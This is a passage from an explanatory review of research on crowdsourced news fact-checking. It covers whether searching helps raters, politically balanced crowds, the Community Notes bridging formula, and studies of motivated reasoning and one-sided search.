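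This fits the idea that poor search results mislead people, but does not show it. The team randomly assigned people to search or not, but did not assign their results, which depended partly on what they typed. Someone who already suspects that the government is engineering a famine may type that phrase, see pages that use it, and call the article true, but they might have believed it without searching. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to copy the headline into their search, and they may also be easier to mislead in general. To find out whether poor results cause false belief, an experimenter would have to randomly assign the results each person sees.

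In the same data, even people who saw only very reliable sites were no less likely to believe the false articles than people who did not search. Reliable results seem to have kept searching from increasing false beliefs, but not to have corrected them. The reliable pages may have covered the general subject, such as food prices, without addressing the false claim itself.

The reference labels may also explain part of the effect. The fact-checkers often disagreed about the articles, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Searching had a weaker effect for the articles they most agreed were false. When the team kept only articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they tested. Some articles labelled false or misleading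 probably mixed accurate facts with a slanted conclusion. A rater who searched could confirm the facts and so call the whole article true, which is a less serious mistake than believing an invented story.

### What the experiments show about politics

If partisans searched mainly for support for their own side, searching should do the most harm when a false article suits the rater's politics. The evidence for this is weak. In the fifth study, a one-standard-deviation increase in the match between a person's politics and the article's slant raised the chance of seeing an unreliable site by 3.7 points (p = 0.083), which could be a small real effect or chance. The harm associated with poor results did not differ significantly between articles that matched the rater's politics and those that didn't. The people whose search results the plug-in captured were about 0.8 points more liberal on a seven-point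 scale than those whose results it missed, so the data are less informative about conservatives.

*Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* found that searching raised belief in false articles by 9 points among people whose politics matched the article and by 12 points among people whose politics did not. Both figures are larger than the overall effect, presumably because the comparison leaves out people or articles with no clear leaning. The difference between them is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't suggest that searching mainly strengthens what partisans already believe.

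Based on these numbers, a search requirement could also narrow the partisan gap and still do harm. Suppose that, without searching, 40% of conservatives and 25% of liberals believe a false article that favours conservatives. If searching raised those shares by 9 and 12 points, 49% of conservatives and 37% of liberals would believe it. The gap would shrink from 15 points to 12, but more people in both groups would be wrong. A platform that measured only agreement between the parties would mistake this for an improvement.

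The experiments give good reason to doubt that searching makes raters more accurate about false news. But neither paper's main results include the partisan gap or the cross-party correlation, so they do not contradict the finding that searching brings the two sides closer together.

### A false belief that searching corrected

Searching can work much better when reliable information is easy to find. Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, tested a false claim, widespread in Japan, that more than 20% of people on welfare there are Zainichi Koreans (long-term Korean residents). Official figures put the share at about 1.7%. One group searched for evidence on this claim, and a comparison group did the same for an unrelated claim about online shopping. Everyone had to spend at least five minutes on the task and paste in the address of the most informative page.

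In the comparison group, 37.9% believed the claim about welfare. Among those who had searched for evidence on it, only 25.6% did. The improvement came from people who felt coldly towards South Korea and were therefore more inclined to believe the claim:

| Feeling towards South Korea | Searched on another topic | Searched on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 50.1% believed it | 26.4% believed it |
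| Warm | 23.1% believed it | 24.9% believed it |

The gap between the two kinds of people fell from 27 points to less than 2, because the people with the stronger bias corrected themselves and the others hardly changed. Supporters of a search requirement hope for exactly this effect, although these people differed in their feelings about a country rather than in party. About half of the people the researchers assigned to each group did not finish, so the results may not hold for less willing raters.

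In a second experiment, with 2,189 people, the researchers tried to bring out confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence for what one already believes. They told one group to look for information that was as agreeable as possible. Belief in the claim fell by 14.7 points in this group, compared with 10.0 among people told to look for accurate information and 6.9 among people who got the original instructions. It is unclear how seriously people took the instruction to find agreeable information, but even those inclined to believe the claim became less likely to believe it.

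People who searched on the claim also came to feel slightly colder towards Koreans, probably because they read hostile pages while searching. One claim is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, especially when it is about a number that the government publishes. Most participants named a neutral, factual page as the most informative. This was the opposite of a data void, so Kobayashi and colleagues and Aslett's team agree that the effect of searching depends largely on what the search turns up.

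Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, give weaker evidence of the same kind. They showed about a hundred people in Switzerland a misleading video about COVID-19 vaccines, then recorded their searches and eye movements. After searching, participants had more positive attitudes towards the vaccines, and only about 8% of the websites they read contained completely false information. But 87% of participants were vaccinated, and because no group watched a video without searching afterwards, their attitudes might have recovered without the searches.

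Official information on vaccines was plentiful by November 2021, when that study took place. Aslett's fourth study also dealt with COVID-19, but searching still increased belief in false articles. Raters evidently need reliable pages about the particular claim, not just the subject, and there may be none for a story that is two days old.

### Reconciling the results with Michigan

The Michigan experiment found that searching brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings closer together and made crowds agree more with journalists. This finding and that of Aslett and colleagues could both be right, because part of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of measure. If searching raised every article's accuracy rating by half a point, Aslett and colleagues would find more belief in false articles, but the Michigan correlations would stay the same because adding a constant does not change a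 correlation.

That explanation is incomplete, because the Michigan searchers did not simply become more trusting. Compared with raters who did no research, they reached a strong consensus on more articles at both ends of the scale, including the end for false or extremely misleading articles.

The choice of articles probably matters more. The Michigan team got its popular articles from the New York University researchers who also ran the Aslett experiments. Those researchers selected them by the same rule, and over nearly the same dates, as the articles in the first three studies, so the two sets probably share many articles. On these popular articles, searching did not bring the parties closer together in the Michigan study either. On the 98 articles from outside the mainstream, searching raised the cross-party correlation only from 0.69 to 0.73, though reading supplied evidence raised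 it to 0.79. Searching helped more on the Facebook articles, which made prominent factual claims that gave raters something specific to look up.

The two experiments' results on accuracy are partly consistent for these articles. Among the 98 from outside the mainstream, the average correlation between one crowd worker and one journalist rose from 0.28 to 0.33 when workers searched. The Aslett results would lead us to expect this if searching raises belief in true articles from low-quality outlets more than in false ones. Raters would then believe both kinds more, but would be better at ranking true articles above false ones.

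The articles' age alone can't explain the difference. The Michigan workers gave their ratings in the first half of March 2020, and Aslett's third study began on 16 March with articles of similar age. Searching still raised belief in the false ones by 6.6 points, almost as much as when they were new. Discernment fell by 1.9 points, compared with 5.0 when the same articles were new, so age may have helped a little, though that difference could be chance.

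The Michigan raters may have been more careful. Besides setting the qualifying quizzes, the team told them that they would lose the work if their predictions of other raters' opinions were too far off. Aslett's team removed people who failed simple attention checks but did not test their political knowledge. Because people with higher digital literacy were less likely to copy headlines, careful screening could reduce the number of searches that end in a data void. Recruiting through Mechanical Turk did not by itself prevent searches from misleading people, since the fifth Aslett study also recruited there and found the largest increase in belief in false articles. In that study, 62% of the search group dropped out, compared with 20% of the other group, which Aslett's team blames on a plug-in that made searchers wait five seconds on each page of results. Those who finished were similar in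 the two groups on the characteristics the team measured, but unmeasured differences could still have affected the size of the effect.

Both teams asked raters to paste a link and allowed them to report that they had found nothing useful, but their instructions differed in other ways. The Michigan team told workers to look for both supporting and challenging evidence. Aslett and colleagues told people who could not find a trusted source to use any source, "even one you don’t trust". This might have led some of them to unreliable pages, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation because results were similar with different instructions.

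Finally, the Michigan team averaged many ratings of each article, whereas the Aslett results describe individuals. Averaging cannot remove an increase in belief that raters share, but whether that increase changes the majority verdict depends on how many raters would have believed the article without searching. If the share who believe a false article rises from 30% to 36%, the majority verdict is still correct, but if it rises from 48% to 54%, the verdict becomes wrong. A search requirement could therefore leave most verdicts unchanged but produce wrong ones on closely contested articles, where a platform most needs help.

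Aslett's team has made its data public, and its surveys asked participants about their ideology. Researchers could calculate the partisan gap for each article with and without searching, and see whether searching brought liberals and conservatives closer together on the same false stories it made them more likely to believe.

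## The case that the make-up of the crowd matters more than searching

A platform could try to control partisan bias without asking raters to search. If it recruits as many conservatives as liberals and combines their ratings well, the two sides' biases may cancel out in the verdict, even though each rater stays as partisan as before. Raters who never search also can't encounter a data void. The best evidence for this approach comes from research on the same Facebook articles that the Michigan team used.

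### Balanced crowds that read only headlines

Allen and colleagues showed each of 1,128 workers the headlines and opening lines of 20 articles, picked at random from 207, so about 100 people rated each article. Half of the workers also saw the publisher's web domain. Every worker answered seven questions on seven-point scales, such as whether the event happened and whether the article was unbiased, and the team averaged the answers into one accuracy score. The three fact-checkers answered the same questions, but they first read the whole article and researched it.

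The team assembled crowds of different sizes by computer to find out how large a crowd needs to be. For a crowd of ten, it drew the ratings of five Democrats and five Republicans for each article, averaged them, and correlated these averages with the fact-checkers' average across all 207 articles. It did this 1,000 times for each crowd size up to 26. The fact-checkers' own scores correlated with one another at 0.62. Crowds of eight workers who saw the publisher correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, and crowds of twelve who didn't see it correlated at 0.57. Neither figure differed significantly from 0.62. Crowds of 22 who saw the publisher reached 0.66, which was significantly higher.

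These crowds agreed with the fact-checkers as well on political articles as on others. Democrats matched the fact-checkers better than Republicans did, but an all-Democrat crowd of 26 was not significantly better than a politically balanced one. Restricting a balanced crowd of that size to people with above-average political knowledge, or to people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking, did not significantly improve it either. Choosing any of these better-performing groups roughly halved the number of raters needed to reach the fact-checkers' level of agreement, but the advantage disappeared in a large crowd.

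### Worse results on new articles

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*. Each day they took the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality outlets (left-leaning, right-leaning and neither) and sent each one to about 90 American adults and a panel of professional fact-checkers. They collected 12,883 ratings of 135 articles, all within 72 hours of publication.

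*A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) reports that a crowd's most common answer matched the fact-checkers' for fewer than 63% of articles, whether the crowd was random or politically balanced. A single fact-checker matched the rest of the panel 72.8% of the time. Crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. Machine-learning models that combined the ratings in more complicated ways reached 68% at best, compared with 69.4% for a fact-checker on the same articles.

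Part of the conflict comes from the benchmarks. Resnick and colleagues point out that Allen's team compared its crowds with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average of three contains less noise than one person's rating, so it is easier to predict. If fact-checkers correlate with each other at 0.62 and vary equally, anything that correlates with their average at 0.66 should correlate with a single fact-checker at only about 0.57. On that fairer comparison, even the crowd of 22 does worse than one fact-checker. The appendix to Allen's paper confirms this, with about fifty workers still doing slightly worse than one fact-checker.

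Godel's comparison was uneven too, though which side it favored is less clear. The team scored the crowd against the full panel, but each fact-checker against only the rest of the panel. A smaller panel gives a noisier verdict, which probably made the individual fact-checker look worse, but the team also counted tied votes as "not misinformation", which may have had the opposite effect. Some of the gap could also be due to chance, because with only 135 articles, a score near 65% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 8 points.

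After these corrections, the two studies' results are closer than their headlines suggest. In both, a crowd that did no research came close to matching a single professional. The remaining difference probably has to do with the articles. Allen's came from mainstream and low-quality outlets, and many were months or years old. When the Michigan team had 98 of the articles from Godel's project rated months later, its workers agreed with journalists less than they did on other articles, but the journalists also agreed less with one another. Articles from low-quality outlets therefore seem hard for everyone to judge, and new ones may be even harder for people without professional experience.

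### What averaging can and cannot remove

In the Michigan model, a large enough crowd averages out the noise but keeps each group's offset. The error of a balanced crowd is then

error = ½ × (liberal offset + conservative offset)

The result depends on how the groups' offsets relate to each other, as three invented articles rated on the seven-point misleadingness scale show. A negative offset means a group is too lenient.

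| | Liberal offset | Conservative offset | Partisan gap | Error of the balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite errors | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Error on one side | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 | +0.75 |
| Shared error | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The crowd's verdict is exactly right on the article that divides the parties most, and furthest off on the one they agree about. Balancing the crowd does not change the partisan gap, because no one's judgment changes. It only makes opposite biases cancel out in the verdict. Balancing halves the error when just one side is wrong, and has no effect when both sides believe the same false story.

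The Michigan data suggest that shared errors are common. By the Spearman–Brown formula, less than 3% of the variation in the average of 54 raters who did no research is noise, so adding more raters would hardly improve it. This panel had equal numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives, but it predicted a held-out journalist's ratings less well than two other journalists did. Eight raters who searched did as well as the two journalists. Across all the articles, searching corrected errors that political balance and more raters could not, but it brought no such gain on political articles.

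The make-up of the panel also made a large difference in that experiment. Without searching, eleven liberals predicted a journalist's ratings as well as two other journalists did, whereas eighteen conservatives could not match a single journalist. After searching, six conservatives could match one. A platform that cared only about agreement with journalists might therefore hire liberals and skip the search, but the journalists may share the liberals' lean. With a balanced panel, the platform doesn't have to decide whether they do.

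Balancing the crowd politically works less well where politics doesn't divide into two camps of similar size. Allen and colleagues note that Democrats and Republicans are about equally numerous in the United States, and warn that elsewhere a majority could use crowd ratings to label falsehoods about a minority as true. A platform could give each group equal weight, but someone would have to decide which groups to include.

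### Volunteers and the bridging formula

Allen's crowds also depended on researchers choosing the raters and assigning them articles. Volunteers who choose what to rate can concentrate on their opponents, as happened in Birdwatch, Twitter's forerunner of Community Notes. Its pilot version displayed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings, whoever had given them. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that Allen, Martel and Rand (2022) found that partisanship often predicted users' judgments better than the content itself did. Users were more likely to judge posts from the other party misleading and to rate notes by its members unhelpful.

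Twitter responded with a method known as bridging, which scores a note by whether people who usually disagree both approve of it. Raters don't state their politics. An algorithm works out their positions from their past ratings, placing people who tend to rate the same notes alike close together on a line. It codes "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

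rating = baseline + rater leniency + note quality + (rater position × note position)

The baseline is the same for every rating. Leniency is how generous a rater is in general. The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides. In practice, left-leaning raters have negative positions and right-leaning raters have positive ones, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), which compares AI-written notes with human-written ones. Note quality is the approval that remains after the algorithm accounts for the other terms.

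Suppose the baseline is 0.4, every rater has a leniency of 0, and raters sit at either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Nine in ten of them are on the left. They rate two notes:

| | Average left rating | Average right rating | Average of all ratings | Note quality | Note position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + (−1 × −0.4) = 0.9 on the left and 0.4 + 0.1 + (1 × −0.4) = 0.1 on the right. Its popularity comes almost entirely from its position. If the platform publishes notes with a quality of at least 0.3 (a cut-off chosen only for illustration), it publishes note B but not note A, although A has the higher average. Recruiting more left-wing raters would raise A's average without changing its quality score.

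The real algorithm also penalises large values, so that a few ratings cannot produce an extreme score. In the version that *Two Fault Lines* fitted to 212.9 million ratings, following X's published code, the penalty on quality is five times as heavy as the penalty on position. When a note divides the two sides, the algorithm therefore tends to attribute its support to position rather than quality. X also applies other checks, including a limit of 0.5 on how far a note's position may be from the centre, but the quality score mostly determines whether a note is published. In an earlier fit, when a published note was paired at random with a rejected one, the published note had the higher quality score 99.3% of the time.

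The formula has no term for whether a note is true, so note A would score just as low if it were an accurate correction that right-wing raters rejected.

### The sources that notes cite

Only note writers have to cite sources, but raters see those sources too. About one note in twenty refers to the work of professional fact-checkers, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. Whether this evidence can reduce partisanship depends partly on whether raters care about a source's quality or only about which side it favours.

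In *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, Solovev and Pröllochs analysed 41,128 notes from October 2022 to June 2023. They measured the slant of the cited sites using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. For notes on non-political posts, a one-standard-deviation increase in source slant was associated with 5.6% lower odds of a "helpful" vote. They found no significant effect on political posts, where partisanship matters most, so raters didn't seem to penalise slanted sources there.

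Each side may have rewarded sources that leaned its way, so that the effects cancelled out, or slanted sources may simply have been more relevant to political claims. The votes don't show which explanation is right, because the study didn't separate left-leaning from right-leaning raters. In the study, about 52% of the notes with rated sources leaned left in their sourcing and 14% leaned right, so conservative raters would often see evidence from outlets they may distrust. But links to professional fact-checkers gave notes the largest boost of any type of source, which counts against the idea that raters reject such evidence wholesale.

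### The price of demanding agreement

X requires approval from both sides before it publishes a note, which makes it hard for either side to use notes against the other. The rule also keeps many accurate corrections from appearing. *Two Fault Lines* found that X published 27.2% of notes about scams but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. Political notes may be worse on average, so these figures alone don't show that the rule suppresses good ones.

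A stronger example comes from Los Angeles. After the mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. In fact, an automated feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before it updated his. Over the two updates he gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) traced 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Fifty-one of the notes corrected it, citing sources such as the county's official results, but none of those 51 became visible to ordinary users. Nearly all had plenty of ratings but remained deadlocked.

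The raters in this case had good evidence available and still did not agree. They did not have to open the links or search, so the case can't show whether a search requirement would have changed their minds. But a county results page is very clear evidence, and a federal prosecutor appointed under Trump had also called the claim false. The agreement rule did have one benefit, since none of the eight notes defending the claim appeared either.

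Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard audited posts on X that made false claims about the vote and found that 93.1% carried no visible note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188. The agreement rule kept notes off at most 93.1% of the posts, because that figure also includes any posts for which nobody had written a note.

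A 2024 audit comes closer to isolating the effect of X's rule for combining ratings. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading election posts. VOA reported that 209 of them (74%) had accurate notes that X did not show to all users. Some of those notes may have been held back because too few people rated them, not because raters disagreed. Either way, the note writers had already done the searching, and X's rule kept their notes from being shown to everyone.

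A small number of partisan raters may be enough to keep helpful notes from appearing. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a simulation by Truong and colleagues, who ran the algorithm on more than 15,000 artificial datasets and found that even a small share of low-quality raters could have this effect. Averaging ratings from a politically balanced crowd is less vulnerable, because a group that always votes against the other side's notes can lower the average but can't block a verdict alone.

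Left and right may also be the wrong groups to balance, or at least not the only ones. *Two Fault Lines* found that a model predicted unseen ratings better when it placed each rater and note on a second scale as well as the left-right one. Notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine had the most extreme positions on this second scale, which the paper interprets as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could include few or many people who distrust health agencies, and how many it includes might affect its verdict on a vaccine story.

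### A search or a larger crowd

For a rough verdict based on headlines, a crowd that doesn't search is much cheaper. Allen's team estimates that ten headline ratings cost about 90 cents per article and take about six minutes of combined work. The savings disappear if raters read whole articles. At the Michigan rates, matching one journalist costs about $4 with either eight people who don't search or four who do. Matching two journalists takes eight searchers and costs $8, while 54 people who did no research cost $27 and still fell short.

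Searching doesn't have to slow a platform down much. In the Michigan experiment, the median time to collect eighteen ratings from one political group was about 17½ hours without research and 18⅓ hours with it. The difference was small because most of that time was spent waiting for workers to take the job. Community Notes has a similar delay. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has usually reached 80% of its audience.

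How much a platform should spend on ratings depends on how it uses them. Resnick and colleagues suggest that cheap ratings may be good enough for deciding which articles to send to fact-checkers, and that searching is worth its cost when the crowd's verdict leads directly to a warning or removal. A platform could also combine the two methods. For 10,000 articles, ten headline ratings each would cost $9,000, and sixteen searchers each would cost $160,000. Screening every article by headline and paying for searches only on the fifth that divided the crowd most would cost $41,000. But this plan would miss false articles that both sides believe, because raters wouldn't disagree about them and so nobody would search for evidence against them.

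## Whether partisan errors come from missing information or from motivation

Whether a platform should pay for searches or only balance its crowd depends partly on why partisans misjudge the news. Some may not know the relevant facts, or may answer without stopping to think. A search requirement should help them, because it gives them facts and slows them down. Others may reason towards a conclusion they prefer, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, and could use a search to collect support for their own side. A balanced crowd can cancel out opposite errors of either kind. Data voids can also affect both kinds of rater, since one with no preferred answer may come across a void by accident and a motivated one may welcome what is in it.

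### Evidence that people reason towards a preferred answer

Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler argue in *The Nature and Origins of Misperceptions* that false political beliefs typically come from motivated reasoning, which limits how much corrective information can do. Much of the classic evidence concerns how people treat arguments. In a 1979 experiment, most people shown mixed evidence on capital punishment accepted the findings that supported their own view and dismissed the rest. Taber and Lodge reported in 2006 that people rate arguments for their own side more favourably and tend to seek them out. Critics of requiring raters to look up evidence fear that raters will search in the same way.

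Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked whether people who are good with numbers are less prone to this bias. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from a fictional experiment. For some, the table showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. For others, it showed whether crime rose or fell with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

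The team chose numbers that would mislead a hasty reader. Suppose, in an invented example, that 200 patients who used the cream got better and 80 got worse, while 90 who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Only 71% of those who used the cream improved, compared with 82% of those who didn't. But a hasty reader could conclude that the cream works, because 200 is more than both 80 and 90.

More numerate people did much better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, answers split along political lines, most widely among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suits their side. If so, a platform that selected its most capable raters and gave them a search engine could end up with a more partisan crowd.

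*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists five later papers that did not find that skill makes the bias worse. The fifth took account of concerns about the earlier replications. One of the other four, by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration policy and added an exercise in active reasoning.

The bias may depend on how hard the evidence is to interpret. *Motivated Numeracy*, a conference poster by Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), reported that people's conclusions leaned towards their ideology, but much less once the researchers simplified the numerical problem. *Sorting fact from fiction* (2026) found that people with higher cognitive ability were better at telling true news from false, even when the right answer contradicted their own position. On some topics, however, higher ability made the bias stronger, and more complex topics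 produced more bias in general. A search that turns up an official vote count may therefore reduce bias more than one that turns up a disputed study.

### Evidence that people don't stop to think

Pennycook and Rand, in *Lazy, not biased*, attribute partisan errors to a lack of thought. In two studies with 3,446 Mechanical Turk workers, they asked people to rate the accuracy of true and false headlines, then gave them the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one puzzle, people must work out the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more. Most people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

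If people use their reasoning to defend their side, those who score higher on the test should be more likely to believe false headlines that suit their politics. The correlations between test scores and belief in false headlines went the other way:

| | False headlines that suit their own side | False headlines that suit the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, Clinton supporters | −0.25 | −0.16 |
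| Study 1, Trump supporters | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Study 2, Clinton supporters | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Study 2, Trump supporters | −0.14 | −0.17 |

Only the −0.08 is small enough to be due to chance. *Beyond “fake news”* (Ross, Rand and Pennycook, 2021) extended this work to hyperpartisan headlines with 1,973 Americans, and the results again supported a positive role for reasoning.

The Pennycook and Rand studies did not require anyone to think harder, so something else about reflective people could explain the correlations between test scores and discernment. The correlations are also modest, at 0.27 in the first study and 0.22 in the second, so test scores account for only about 7% and 5% of the differences in discernment between people. The second study excluded 33 people for looking headlines up, so its results describe unaided judgment.

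Participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the headlines suited their own side. Pennycook and Rand count this as evidence against motivated reasoning, but people can be good at telling true from false and still show the leniency that Sultan and colleagues found. On Community Notes, for example, more politically motivated users are more biased in how they flag posts, yet they tell accurate posts from misleading ones at least as well as other users.

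More thought might not narrow the partisan gap either. In the second study, more reflective people in both camps were less likely to believe false headlines that favoured Democrats, with similar correlations (−0.20 for Clinton supporters and −0.17 for Trump supporters). If both sides lower their ratings of false headlines by the same amount, they become more accurate but the gap stays the same. In the Michigan experiment, searching narrowed the gap on political articles without bringing the crowd's average closer to the journalists' ratings. New information explains that result better than extra effort does.

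### Different beliefs without any motive

People can also disagree about evidence because they started with different beliefs, even if neither side cares which answer is right. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two standard experimental designs cannot rule this out. In one, researchers describe the same method as reaching either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion, as Kahan's team did with the gun ban. In the other, they attribute the same information to the person's own party or the opposing one. Both designs change how welcome the information is and also how well it fits what the person already believes.

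For example, suppose a conservative thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true and a liberal thinks it is 30% likely. Both then read a web page that calls it false. Before reading, each thought there was a 60% chance that the page was reliable, meaning always right, and a 40% chance that it was no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the page is reliable is now

0.6 × P(claim is false) / (0.6 × P(claim is false) + 0.4 × 0.5)

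This gives 38% for the conservative and 68% for the liberal. They now disagree about the source, and an observer might call the conservative biased for distrusting it, though neither of them prefers one answer to the other. Their beliefs about the claim still move closer together, especially if they read a second, independent page that also calls it false:

| | Conservative | Liberal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
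| Before reading | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| After one page | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| After two pages | 20% | 3% | 17 points |

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, raise the same problem for research on climate change. Someone who rejects a scientific report may be protecting a conclusion, or may find its source less credible than others do.

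How people rate evidence can also be a poor guide to whether it changed their minds. In a 1987 study, Ziva Kunda gave people research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the research more than other people did, which looks like motivated reasoning, but they also substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. A rater might criticise a source and still change her rating because of it.

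Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, describe this coffee study and use a design that allows for prior beliefs. Participants estimated how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. After each estimate they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was right two times out of three, and later they estimated again. Someone who starts at 60% and sees FALSE should drop to 43%, so a bigger or smaller drop departs from Bayes' rule. Across two studies, more analytic people came closer to the correct answer, and there was little evidence that analytic thinking magnified political bias. The task left little room for interpretation, whereas raters who search have to choose which pages to read and work out what they mean.

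*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) tested for motivated reasoning using realistic information about American ballot propositions. The order in which an unbiased person learns things should not affect her final belief, so the study varied that order. In the first experiment, participants learned which party's supporters backed a proposition either before or after reading reasons for and against it. The order made no detectable difference, even though the endorsements strongly influenced participants' views.

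In the second experiment, researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those who argued against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Knowing which side they would argue seems to have changed how they took in the information.

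Rating an article is closer to evaluating than to arguing, so requiring raters to search for evidence may help. But a rater who must find a link to defend a verdict she has already given is much like someone preparing an argument. Platforms should therefore ask for the link before the verdict, as the Michigan team did. This problem may be worse for Community Notes writers, who often start from the view that a post is wrong and then look for sources to cite.

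### Paying people to be accurate

If partisan errors came only from missing facts, paying people to be accurate would not reduce them. Researchers tested this in four experiments with 3,364 Americans. In the first, 462 people judged 16 political headlines, half of them true, and a random half of the people could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. The researchers measured partisan bias as the number of congenial headlines people called true minus the number of uncongenial headlines they called true.

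The payment cut this bias by 31%, from 1.91 headlines to 1.31. The average number of correct answers rose only from 10.43 to 11.01. Most of the improvement came from true headlines that favoured the other party. People called 38% of these true without payment and 52% with it. Across the four experiments, payment had no clear effect on belief in false headlines.

Participants received no new information, so lack of knowledge cannot explain the part of the bias that disappeared. Payment may have made them less partisan or just more attentive, since they also spent slightly longer on each headline. The effect was almost three times as large for uncongenial true headlines as for congenial ones (0.47 and 0.17 standard deviations), which suggests that motivation played some part. But people probably also had more room to improve on the uncongenial headlines.

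Some paid participants may have guessed what fact-checkers would say instead of giving their own opinion. To check for this, the fourth experiment included a group that received no payment but read a short message about the value of accuracy and expected feedback on their answers. This group rated 44% of the true headlines that went against their politics as true, compared with 35% in the group that got neither message nor payment. Payment therefore probably changed some people's actual judgments, although the message did not significantly reduce the overall measure of partisan bias.

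About 70% of the bias remained even when people could earn a dollar for being accurate. Missing information or different prior beliefs could explain much of what remained, and a search might reduce that part. A dollar may also have been too little to overcome a strong partisan motive. A platform could pay for accuracy as well as require a search, but it would need reference labels to decide who had earned the bonus. Raters who think fact-checkers are biased might then just learn to imitate them.

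### One-sided searches by honest people

People who want the truth can still search in a one-sided way, because their beliefs influence what they type. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined this in 21 studies with 9,906 people, mostly on subjects that don't divide the parties. In one study, people gave their views on topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, then wrote search terms to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned in one direction. That direction tended to match what the person already believed, but only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24).

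In another study, participants chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% said they had written their search term to confirm a belief. People may not admit or notice doing this, but the result suggests that much one-sided searching is unintentional.

Search wording can strongly affect what people conclude. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", and afterwards the groups' opinions differed by 1.39 standard deviations. The difference was smaller for other topics, down to 0.29 for crime rates. In the earlier example, suppose the conservative and the liberal each search and find a single page that agrees with them. If they don't allow for the effect of their search terms, the conservative's belief rises to 94% and the liberal's falls to 10%. The gap between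 them grows from 50 points to 84, although both are trying to be accurate.

Search terms seem to explain only a small part of why people keep their beliefs. In a study of 751 people, some searched for information on caffeine in their own words, while others had to use the balanced search "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own words, two people who started one point apart on the belief scale ended up 0.64 points apart on average. Among those who used the balanced search, the gap was 0.55 points. The direction of people's own search terms accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64 points, or about 7%.

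Asking people to search again did not help in a small study of 130 people, perhaps because they did not notice that their first search had been one-sided. Another remedy is to ask people to consider the opposite, an instruction that the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston tested in 1984. Leung and Urminsky tried a version of it with 431 people, whom they assigned to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Without the prompt, the two groups ended up 1.67 points apart. Having people first think about how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs reduced the gap by almost half, to 0.87 points. Adding such a prompt would cost a platform very little.

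The researchers also built a search engine that added balanced results to people's searches without telling them. This changed people's average beliefs, and they found the results just as useful and relevant as those from their own searches. But the study compared averages, so it does not show that people who started with opposite views ended up closer together.

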